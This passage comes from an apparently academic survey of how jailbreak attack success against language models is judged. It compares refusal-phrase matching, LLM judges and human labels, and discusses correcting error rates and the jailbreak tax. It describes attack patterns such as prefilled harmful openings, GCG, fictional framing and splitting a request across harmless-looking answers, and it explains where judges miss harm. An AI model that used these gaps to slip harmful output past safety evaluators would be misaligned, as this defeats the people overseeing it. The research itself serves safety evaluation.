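For the recovery training, Qi and colleagues used 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with harmless requests to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The training reduced the share of harmful responses from 57.0% to 4.5%, even when 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. Because the openings were identical in both tests, a researcher who checked only the opening would conclude that the defence does nothing, although it prevented more than nine tenths of the harmful responses.

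This clearly violates Prentice's fourth criterion, full mediation, because the training still greatly changes the outcome among responses with the same surrogate value. The training also reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for an input likely to produce an affirmative opening, from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests. In that test the model could open with a refusal, so part of the drop may come from fewer affirmative openings.

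A response that agrees and then refuses may or may not count as a successful jailbreak, depending on which part of the text the string rule checks. For example, "Sure, here is how to steal the biscuits. I cannot help with that." counts as a success under a prefix match, or under a search for refusal phrases that covers only the opening. A search of the whole text finds the refusal and correctly counts the attempt as a failed one. *GuidedBench* lists such responses as one type of false success, provided that the model gives no useful information before it refuses. If the model gives the instructions and then adds a disclaimer, the response still counts as harmful.

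Recovery training has limits. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 after 500 tokens of harmful text. It refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. Their defence interrupts the model at regular intervals and inserts the marker that normally opens its turn, which often leads it to refuse. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. A response under this defence might open with agreement, continue for a hundred tokens and then refuse. Its harm depends on what those hundred tokens contain, which can't be judged from the opening or the refusal.

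Newer training methods also affect more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, its proposed method suppressed the answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models, which reason in writing before they answer, to recover from unsafe reasoning and refuse. The more developers adopt such methods, the less reliably an affirmative opening will predict the rest of the response.

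### Answers that only look like successes

Many false successes contain no refusal. Attacks often disguise a request, and the model may respond to the disguise. One model tested by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, only translated the request back. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes models that treat a scrambled request as a puzzle to decipher, ask what the user wants without revealing anything, or write a story with no harmful detail that would work in reality.

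Incoherent text also passes a search for refusal phrases. Some of the responses that Nguyen and colleagues got from Llama 2 without a jailbreak were incoherent but contained words from the request.

Other responses are fluent but answer a different question. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a request about physical assault that produced an answer about assault on the internet. An attack that rewords the request can itself change the question, for example from the theft of sensitive information to ordinary theft.

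Liu and colleagues compared string matching with human judgement on 200 AdvBench requests, using five attacks on each of four older models. Five graduate students judged the responses by majority vote. Averaged over the 20 combinations of attack and model, the attacks' success rate was 70% according to a search for refusal phrases and 11% according to the students. At least 84% of the successes counted by the search were therefore false. The gap was widest for an attack that hides the request in a coding task. On Vicuna, the search counted 94.0% of these attacks as successes, and the students counted 2.0%.

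Liu and colleagues also used a language model to sort the failures into four kinds: refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers and incorrect answers. Unhelpful answers were common across attacks. The researchers attribute this to the disguise, which fills the response with other material and leaves only a few vague lines about the actual request.

Incorrect answers were rare, but the method probably undercounts them. It checks for detail before correctness, so an answer that is both vague and wrong counts as unhelpful rather than incorrect. It also compares each response with a reference answer compiled from the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and an error in the reference could hide the same error in the response. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) had already warned that jailbroken models invent instructions, and that phrase lists can't recognise invalid ones.

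The number of false successes also depends on the model under attack. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* used a trained classifier, not string matching, and people checked its results. False-positive rates were 2% and 3% on two Claude models, but 38% and 43% on two models with additional defences. A judge that works well on models without such defences can therefore make a defence look weaker than it is.

### People's verdicts on 330 non-refusals

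In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built JailMeter-Eva, a dataset that tests how well the absence of a refusal indicates a harmful answer. They wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories such as harassment, violence and self-harm. They applied 11 attacks to every question and sent the resulting 660 inputs to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They then discarded responses that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize" and labelled 330 of the rest.

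*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* labels 73 of its 330 responses, or 22%, as successful. The responses come from eight attacks, and each counted as a success if the model had understood the question and given a complete, clear and relevant answer. To check the labels, three annotators independently judged 100 of the responses and reached high agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.86). A program that searched for the discarded phrases would count all 330 as successes and be wrong about 257 of them.

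The 22% is the chance that a response without a refusal phrase really answers the question, for one model and one mix of attacks. It isn't an attack success rate, because the total leaves out refusals. Liu and colleagues' averages imply a comparable figure of at most 16% for other models.

Under the labelling rule, an answer that gives half of the necessary steps counts as a failure, though it might help someone who can work out the other half. An answer can also count as complete without anyone trying the steps. The dataset can't show how many harmful answers a phrase search misses, because Huang and colleagues removed any harmful answers that contained an apology.

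In a retest of the 11 attacks on 12 models, using an automated judge trained to apply the same standard, some attacks scored far below the rates in their original papers. Most of these attacks restate the question, split it up or keep refining it. The model often agreed to help but answered a question that had drifted from the original.

### Wrong facts and steps in the wrong order

A response can be relevant and detailed but still be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAV, a method that checks whether a response's instructions would work. A language model splits the response into steps and searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant. It then works out from a shuffled list which steps have to come before others, so that the original order doesn't influence it, and checks whether the response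 follows the required order. Finally, it scores from 0 to 1 how well someone could achieve the harmful aim by following the response. Any score above 0.25 counts as a successful jailbreak, which is a low threshold.

Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to responses that four public benchmarks had already labelled as successful jailbreaks. They used only responses with ordered steps.

| Benchmark | Successes checked | Reclassified as invalid |
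|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 26 (51.0%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (34.7%) |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22.1%) |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 |

Altogether, SEAV rejected 58 of 245 successes, or 24%. Most of the rejected responses contained false claims or faulty procedures, and few were refusals. The original labels mostly reflect whether the model did not refuse or seemed to comply. Wu and colleagues attribute JailbreakQR's clean result to better labels.

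Nobody adjudicated the disagreements, so the 58 cases are not proven labelling errors. Another test gives some idea of SEAV's reliability. It used 154 responses in which models had deliberately given a false answer that looked harmful, so a perfect judge would accept none of them. SEAV accepted 42.2%, a plain language-model judge accepted 57.8%, and a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were accepted 95.5%. SEAV evidently misses many errors, so the true share of invalid successes could be above 24%.

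SEAV's results also depend on which language model does the checking. With a different model, SEAV accepted only 18.2% of the deliberately false answers, so the counts in the table might have been quite different.

The order of steps matters because many harmful requests ask for a procedure. In a sample of 807 responses from five benchmarks, 39.9% consisted of ordered steps. To test whether judges detect a wrong order, Wu and colleagues prepared 137 harmless procedures from the how-to website wikiHow in three versions: the original order, another valid order, and an order that put some step before one it depends on. Among procedures that SEAV accepted in the original order, it rejected 61.0% in the wrong order and 9.6% in the other valid order. The judge that scored answers on how specific and convincing they were rejected only 1.5% of those in the wrong order. A search for refusal phrases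 would normally reject none, because shuffling the steps doesn't change which phrases they contain.

SEAV checks what a response includes more than what it leaves out, so an instruction such as "tighten until secure" can pass without the detail that someone would need. Wu and colleagues also point out that correctness isn't always the right standard. If a model gives a false recipe for a chemical weapon, the attacker may gain nothing, but the model should still have refused, and a developer has good reason to count the response as a failure of the model's safeguards.

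### Harmful answers that string matching misses

In all 20 of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, searching for refusal phrases gave a higher success rate than human judgment did. Missed successes therefore seem to be a smaller problem for phrase lists than false successes. Missed successes are also harder to study, because someone has to read all the responses that the program counted as failures, which may include thousands of ordinary refusals.

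Nobody seems to have measured how often exact or prefix matching misses a harmful answer because of its wording. But a fixed target does affect the search for attacks. *AmpleGCG* (2024) found that the target loss poorly predicted which attacks worked, and Yang and colleagues got more compliance when they relaxed the requirement for fixed wording.

Refusal-phrase matching can classify a helpful answer as a refusal because it contains a disclaimer, a weakness that *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* acknowledges in its own keyword program. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, their grading model found a successful answer to all 50 requests for one attack on Vicuna, but the phrase search found one for only 46. If the grading model was right, the search missed at least 8% of the successes.

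A larger error appears in *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which studies questions about culture, not harmful requests. It uses a phrase search followed by a small language model to detect refusals. Human reviewers read 500 responses labelled as refusals and confirmed that at least 123 of them, about a quarter, were answers. Much of the error came from two models that tend to write long, hedged and off-topic responses. This figure is a share of the labelled refusals, so it doesn't show what share of all answers the procedure mislabelled as refusals.

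Phrase lists are more accurate when nobody is attacking the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested one on responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a set that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The list's labels matched the human consensus on 90.0% of the responses, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. Some of string matching's errors probably occur because attacks push models into responses that the lists' makers didn't foresee.

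String matching errs in both directions when responses aren't in English. A test for an English opening misses a harmful answer in Zulu, and a search for English refusal phrases misses a refusal in Zulu. No false-negative rate seems to be available for these cases either, but one multilingual safety study, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), shows how uncertain the counts can be even with language models as judges. For 97.7% of a sample of responses from Google's Gemini, three judges agreed on whether the model had refused. But replacing one judge with another raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. The second judge flagged 266 responses that the first had passed, while the first flagged only five that the second had passed. If the second judge was always right, the first missed 64% of the unsafe responses, but if the first was always right,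 the second raised 266 false alarms.

Reasoning models make string matching harder still because they write out their reasoning before they answer. A prefix match fails if the response opens with reasoning, whatever comes later. A search for refusal phrases can reject a harmful answer because the model considered refusing in its reasoning. It can also count a noncompliant response as a success. Tan and colleagues found that gpt-oss's reasoning rarely contains the listed phrases, even when the model isn't complying.

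*SafeChain* (2025) measured the combined effect on responses from six reasoning models. Refusal-phrase matching was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 88.2% for Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier. The F1 score, which is high only if a test both finds most unsafe responses and raises few false alarms, was 59.3% for phrase matching and 86.1% for Llama Guard. Phrase matching's accuracy and F1 score don't show how many unsafe responses it missed. If the F1 score refers to unsafe responses, it could have missed anywhere from none to about 58% of them. A model can also produce harmful content in its reasoning and then politely refuse in its answer, which doesn't keep the content from an attacker who can read the reasoning.

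An attacker can also combine several answers that each look harmless, as the small model did in the experiments by Glukhov and colleagues. Most judges can't detect this because they score one response at a time, as SEAV does. For attacks that take several turns, JailMeter-Eva labels only the last response. A false-negative rate for single responses wouldn't measure the problem, since a judge could correctly label every answer harmless while the attacker still ends up with a working procedure. To detect it, a judge would have to score everything the attacker has collected.

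## Judges and harm-graded scores compared with string matching

String matching ignores most of a response's content. A judge that reads the whole response can avoid many of the resulting errors. But judges disagree with one another, partly because they make mistakes and partly because they use different definitions of success.

### How each judge reaches a verdict

A refusal-phrase search compares the response with a list of phrases and doesn't use the request, so it can't distinguish an answer from a change of subject. The other judges all check the response against the request in some way.

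The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 trained only to classify whether a response is an instance of a described harmful behaviour. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, instead used a single prompt to get a yes-or-no verdict from Llama 3, a general-purpose model. Because of its safety training, Llama 3 often refused to judge when they used a prompt from earlier work, and a smaller version often refused even with their new prompt.

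Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They had tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and had found mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. In their method, StrongREJECT, a language model first reasons in writing about how well the response answers the request. It then decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

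$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model explains how to open a neighbour's shed and gets a 4 for specificity and a 3 for being convincing. The rescaled ratings are 0.75 and 0.5, so the answer scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does gibberish with the lowest rating on both scales. A convincing answer can still be false, which is why a judge with these two criteria accepted nearly all of the deliberately wrong answers that Wu and colleagues gave it.

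JADES, a method from 2025, splits the request into weighted sub-questions. For the shed, the sub-questions might be which tool fits the lock (0.4) and how to use it (0.6). A language model finds the sentences in the response that bear on each sub-question and scores each sub-answer on a five-level scale. If the response names the right tool but barely explains its use, the scores might be 1 and 0.25, for a total of $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.55$. The usual threshold for a success is 0.25.

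Huang and colleagues developed the judge JailMeter alongside JailMeter-Eva. JailMeter first extracts the parts of a response that bear on the original question, refining the selection over several rounds. This removes the stories, code and other material that a jailbreak often adds. It then counts a success only if the extracted text captures the harmful intent and answers the question completely.

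These rules can give different verdicts on the same response even if no judge makes a mistake. An answer with half of the necessary steps would probably pass the JADES threshold but fail JailMeter's completeness test.

### People's scores for 17 attacks

In 2024, Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and seven other automated judges with human ratings. They applied 17 attacks to 60 requests and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Few of the attacks worked, so they added Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 responses from 1 to 5 before the $2,500 budget ran out. The median of the five ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, served as the true score.

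| Judge | Bias | Average error on responses that people scored above 0 | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.484 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rating from 1 to 10 | +0.152 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.196 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained version | −0.023 | 0.244 | 0.900 |

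Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, so phrase matching overrated responses by almost half the scale. The moderation service underrated them because it checks for openly offensive or dangerous content, and a harmful answer can use neutral language.

The rank correlation compares how the judge and people order the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Phrase matching's −0.394 suggests that it tended to favour the attacks that people rated as less harmful. With only 17 attacks, two unrelated orders would have a correlation at least this far from zero about 12% of the time, though chance can't explain correlations above 0.8. The study therefore shows that phrase matching failed to rank the attacks usefully, but not that it reliably reverses the order.

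The HarmBench classifier gives only a yes or a no, yet it ranked the attacks almost as well as StrongREJECT. Most of the improvement over phrase matching therefore seems to come from evaluating the content of responses. StrongREJECT's graded score has a clearer advantage on individual responses that people found partly harmful, where its average error was 0.196, compared with 0.239 for the classifier.

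The same team designed StrongREJECT and the human study, and both measure how useful an answer is to an attacker. StrongREJECT's close agreement with the human ratings is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement in an independent test.

### Why one phrase search has several error rates

In 2024, Chao and colleagues also compared judges with three experts, who labelled 200 responses to jailbreaks and 100 responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it counts as successes, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful responses it misses.

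| Judge | Agreement with people | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, one prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Phrase matching and GPT-4 missed the same number of harmful responses, so phrase matching did worse only because it raised far more false alarms. The rates in the table imply that 110 of the 300 responses were harmful, while phrase matching counted about 222 as harmful.

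*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* found the same pattern in 100 responses to AdvBench requests. Its phrase search and its GPT-4 judge each missed 13.2% of the harmful responses, but the phrase search wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), however, reports a false-positive rate of only 23% for its phrase search. The choice of test responses may explain the difference. Chao and colleagues added 100 harmless examples to the JailbreakBench test set. A model's answer to a harmless question normally contains no refusal phrase, so a phrase search counts it as a jailbreak. If the search flagged all 100 of these examples, it flagged only about 24% of the other harmless responses in that set.

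A phrase search counts almost any response that isn't a stock refusal as a successful attack. Its false-positive rate is therefore roughly the share of failed attacks that don't produce a stock refusal, for example because the model rambles or misunderstands. In JailMeter-Eva, which contains no stock refusals, the rate is 100% by design. An error rate depends on both the judge and the set of responses, so a researcher can't assume that a rate from one study holds in another.

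Judges that read for content can still miss many harmful answers. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* chose Llama Guard as its judge because it had the lowest false-positive rate and agreed with people about 80% of the time. On the responses in JailbreakBench, Llama Guard again produced few false positives but missed 60.9% of the harmful answers.

### Six judges on the same responses

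In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Yujie Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, and Mu counted its partly successful jailbreaks as successes. JailMeter-Eva has the 330 non-refusals. Five of the judges depend on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that any differences would come from the method. Mu ran the sixth, the HarmBench classifier, as released.

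JADES did best on both JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. On JailbreakQR, it agreed with people 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. Its false-positive rate there was 5.8%. The published scores for JailMeter-Eva are enough to work out most of the error counts.

| Judge | Accuracy | False successes (of 257 failures) | False-positive rate | Missed successes (of 73) | Success rate it would report |
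|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 22% | 257 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 85.5% | 30 | 11.7% | 18 | 26% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 15 | 5.8% | 8 | 24% |
| JADES | 95.2% | 10 | 3.9% | 6 | 23% |

The true success rate is 22%. The single-prompt judge's estimate is close to this, even though 48 of its verdicts are wrong, because its false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. Its accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, since a judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 78% of the time.

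Mu attributes the success of JADES and StrongREJECT to their structure. Both divide the judgement into smaller questions, whereas the JailbreakBench judge gives one overall verdict. This explanation is fairly convincing because all three use the same language model, but that doesn't prove the structure helped.

Each set of responses comes from a team that also proposed one of the judges, so that judge may share its team's assumptions about what counts as a success. JailbreakQR comes from the developers of JADES, so JADES's result on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence than its result on JailbreakQR. Huang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 97.27% for JailMeter on their own set, JailMeter-Eva, or about nine errors. In Mu's test on the same set, JailMeter did worse than both JADES and StrongREJECT. The language model that the judges shared in that test may suit JailMeter less well than the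 one its developers used.

### Judges that miss most of the harm

Phrase matching mainly overcounts successes, but some judges that read for content undercount them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models on 596 responses from HarmBench. The small models got a short prompt and had to answer yes or no. Precision is the share of a judge's successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that it finds. Together they give an estimate of the success rate each judge would report.

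| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same responses would make a model look highly vulnerable or almost perfectly safe, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four, so someone who checked only the successes it reported would find few mistakes. The low recall may be partly due to the wording of the prompt, which Gao did not try to improve. The responses also come from the set on which HarmBench's developers validated their classifier, which may make that classifier look more accurate than it is.

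Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, examined how small judges label the harmful answers they miss. Eight language models classified the same 900 responses from Google's Gemma 3 as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The smallest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with a reference judge on 78.0% of the responses, but it labelled no response as compliance, whereas the reference judge labelled 128. Most of the responses were refusals, so a judge could get most labels right without recognising any successful attacks.

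Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 of the 128 cases as evasion and the rest as refusal. Bin Safi thinks the small judges react to how an answer is framed. The instructions define evasion as retreating into fiction, disclaimers or general education without harmful detail, and several attacks hide a harmful answer in one of these forms. On another model's responses, Llama 3.1 8B and a second small judge identified none of the 26 compliant answers to attacks that used a fictional frame.

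The judges agreed much better, at least in relative terms, on whether a model had refused than on whether it had complied. On that other model, their estimates of the compliance rate ran from 1.0% to 24.8%, while their estimates of the non-refusal rate ran from 38.4% to 61.4%. This favours measures that count refusals. But the line between refusal and non-refusal isn't sharp either. Some responses to a request about stealing card data explain how to protect it, and ruling that these are evasions, not refusals, raised one judge's estimate of the non-refusal rate by 8.9 points.

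Human labels suggest that the reference judge also missed harmful answers. With the labelled sample weighted to represent all 900 responses, people found compliance in 28.2% of Gemma 3's responses, and the reference judge found it in 14.9%. The human figure is very close to the judge's non-refusal rate for Gemma 3, 28.4%, but for the other model people found compliance in 27.1% of responses and the judge found no refusal in 52.0%. The labelled samples were small, so neither comparison is precise.

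These failures don't show that prompted judges in general miss harm. Llama 3 70B missed only 5.5% of harmful responses in JailbreakBench, and compliance rates from the larger judges in Bin Safi's study were much more similar. To catch the failure, Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses the judge put in each class. If a judge labeled 300 responses as evasions and none as compliance, that would be a reason to read some of the evasions.

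### Overlap with a reference answer

ROUGE and METEOR, two older measures from research on summaries and translation, can also score a response by comparing it with a harmful answer prepared in advance. A simple form of ROUGE measures the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. If the reference for the biscuit theft is "wait until noon" and the response says "go at noon", one of the three reference words matches, so the score is one third.

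This is similar to exact matching, except that the reference is a whole harmful answer rather than just an agreeable opening, and a partial match gets partial credit.

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 20 judges and measures of this kind. It counts a response as harmful if the response is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. Each request had a reference answer, four other harmful responses and eight harmless ones that were safe, irrelevant or useless. A judge earned points for scoring harmful responses above harmless ones, up to a maximum of 1.

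ROUGE and METEOR beat the existing language-model judges, although no existing method scored above 0.823. The language models tended to overrate responses that agreed to help but offered nothing useful, even when instructed to treat such responses as harmless. A search for an affirmative opening has partly the same weakness. ROUGE gives these empty agreements low scores because they share few words with a full answer. Instructions that spelled out the three criteria made the language models better judges. Further training on 300 examples, which the team built with the help of the overlap measures, produced the best judge in the comparison.

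Overlap works for this purpose only if the reference covers what a harmful answer would say. A response that describes a different but equally effective method would score low. Zou and colleagues had the same objection to using a complete answer as an attack's target. A response that copies the reference but changes one crucial quantity would score high despite being useless. *HarmMetric Eval* tests only whether a measure ranks responses to the same request correctly, so a researcher who wants a success rate still has to choose a cut-off.

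### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, one can estimate the true success rate from the one it reports. The starting point is the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues, with $a$ for the true rate and $\mathrm{TPR}$ equal to 1 minus the false-negative rate:

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a) = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,a.$$

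The reported rate therefore rises linearly from $\mathrm{FPR}$ when no attack works to $\mathrm{TPR}$ when every attack works. With phrase matching's error rates in JailbreakBench, that range is 64% to 91%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 64% of requests, and the reported rates of any two models could differ by at most 27 percentage points.

Solving for the true rate gives

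$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the two equally vulnerable models that scored 60% and 46%, the correction gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)$ and $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)$. Both are 50%.

Gao proposes a simpler correction for judges that flag too much, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. The result is the share of all responses that the judge correctly counts as successes, $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a$, which is close to $a$ only if the judge misses very little. For the HarmBench classifier, the correction turns 53% into 44%, near the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it turns 8% into slightly less than 8%. Gao notes that it doesn't fix low recall. Dividing by recall as well would recover the true rate on those responses, but precision changes with the share of attacks that work, so precision measured on one set may be wrong for another.

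A current example is the judge behind the leaderboard of the research organisation FAR.AI, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe. A language model scores each response from 0 to 1 in three ways: how fully it complies, how relevant it is, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contains. A success needs at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%. If it reports a success rate of 30%, the corrected rate is

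$$a = \frac{0.30-0.023}{0.764-0.023} \approx 0.37.$$

This judge underestimates how often attacks succeed, whereas phrase matching usually overestimates it. The size of the correction depends on the subject, because the judge missed 33% of true successes in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. With the same false-positive rate in both, a reported success rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 43% in biology and 32% in cybersecurity.

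The correction can also fail. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. At the biology miss rate, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, so no attack could pass. But ten attacks passed in biology on Grok 4.3, one of the tested models, so the judge must miss a smaller share of successes when an attack is strong. Part of the reason may be that, for the two most vulnerable models, half of the labelled responses were ones the judge had already flagged. When the judge flags most of an attack's responses, fewer are left for it to miss, and the miss rate in the labelled sample no longer applies.

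The judge that Maple and colleagues used is an even clearer example, because its false-positive rate was higher than the success rate it reported on the benchmark. With the judge's miss rate of 16.4%, the formula gives an impossible true success rate of −42%. The labelled responses came from only 15 requests and didn't include two of the attacks that the team added later, so there is little reason to expect the same error rates on the benchmark.

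Chouldechova and colleagues give examples of how such shifts arise. A rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often misclassified one style of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Another judge flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker, which an attack that confuses the model could make more common. The researchers recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. This requires more labelling, but without it the corrected score may still be wrong.

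Even with the right error rates, the correction magnifies uncertainty when a judge is weak. For phrase matching in JailbreakBench, $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ is about 0.27, so a 5-point margin of error in the reported rate becomes nearly 19 points in the corrected rate, before allowing for errors in $\mathrm{TPR}$ and $\mathrm{FPR}$.

### Full marks for an answer anyone could find

All of these comparisons use human verdicts on responses as the ground truth. A corrected success rate therefore estimates how often people would call an answer harmful, rather than how much uplift it provides.

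For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose 313 questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. They did so because labellers can check the answers, moderately capable models can answer the questions, and publishing the responses gives nobody dangerous new information. But a jailbreak could earn full marks on every question and still provide almost no uplift, because a perfect answer saves an attacker at most an hour of work. A high score does show that the model stopped refusing and wrote something specific, which may matter on harder questions.

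Harder questions would make uplift possible but also make the judge difficult to validate. For the leaderboard, FAR.AI wrote technical requests about weapons and cyberattacks and had outside experts review them. Team members without expertise in those subjects labelled the responses. They counted a technical answer as a success if it was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, but nobody had to establish that it was accurate. The 2.3% and 23.6% error rates are measured against this standard, so they don't show how often a flagged answer would work.

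Maple and colleagues try to build something like uplift into the score. They rate enablement as 0 if a response gives no help, 1 if it gives background or widely available information, and 2 if it gives actionable information that materially increases the user's ability to do harm. An answer copied from an encyclopedia should therefore get a 1 at most. Enablement is hard to rate because the rater has to know what is widely available and what would help. Nine people who labelled the same 40 responses reached an agreement of 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.63 on enablement. The final verdict also doesn't require enablement, since for most kinds of harm a response counts as unsafe if it endorses the harmful act, even if it gives the user no help.

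## How much capability survives a jailbreak

A judge can find that a jailbroken answer is vague or wrong, but can't tell from the answer alone whether the model lacked the knowledge or the jailbreak degraded its answer. If jailbreaks usually degrade answers, an attacker who gets past a refusal still gets less than the model knows. If they don't, the attacker gets everything the model knows about the subject, which tends to increase with each new model.

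### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of quality its name and a formula. They measure it on questions with known answers. Let $B$ be the share of questions the model gets right when it has no reason to refuse. Let $U$ be the share of right answers among the questions that the jailbroken model answers at all. The jailbreak tax is

$$\text{tax} = \frac{B - U}{B}.$$

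Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its developer then trains it to refuse all of them, and a jailbreak gets it to answer 50, 30 of them correctly. $B$ is 80% and $U$ is 30/50, or 60%. The tax is a relative loss, so the drop of 20 percentage points is divided by the original 80%, which gives 25%. The same drop would be a tax of 50% for a model that started at 40%.

The attack success rate in this example is 50%, but the formula doesn't include it. Leaving out the refused questions keeps the strength of the attack separate from the quality of the answers. However, $B$ covers all 100 questions, while $U$ covers only the 50 that the model answered. If those were the easy ones, the tax would look too small.

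Multiple-choice questions limit how large the measured tax can get. With four options, a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about 25% right by guessing, so if it scored 80% before the jailbreak, its tax would be about 69%.

### Separating willingness from ability

An ordinary jailbreak test can't measure the jailbreak tax, which is the capability a model loses when it is jailbroken. A low score may mean that the model still refused to help or that the attack made it less able to answer. Researchers can't compare the jailbroken answer with a normal one, because the model refuses without the jailbreak. They have tried three designs that avoid this problem.

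| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send jailbroken harmful requests to a model that doesn't refuse | Uses the kind of request that matters | Someone has to judge how good the answers are |
| Put harmless questions through the jailbreak | The right answers are known | The model has no reason to hold back |
| Teach a model to refuse harmless questions, then jailbreak it | The right answers are known, and the attack has a refusal to overcome | The refusal is artificial |

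In 2024, Souly and colleagues ran both of the first two kinds of experiment with 37 jailbreaks. They first measured how willing each jailbreak made three ordinary models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, to respond to their 313 harmful requests, by searching the responses for refusal phrases. Then they sent the same jailbroken requests to Dolphin, the model trained not to refuse, so that differences in its StrongREJECT scores would reflect ability rather than willingness. They also gave GPT-4o jailbroken versions of 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

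In both experiments, the jailbreaks that got past refusal most often tended to produce the worst answers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on string matching. But string matching may have created part of this pattern. A jailbreak that reduces a model's output to gibberish also removes the refusal phrases, so it would appear to make the model more compliant even though it only made the model less capable.

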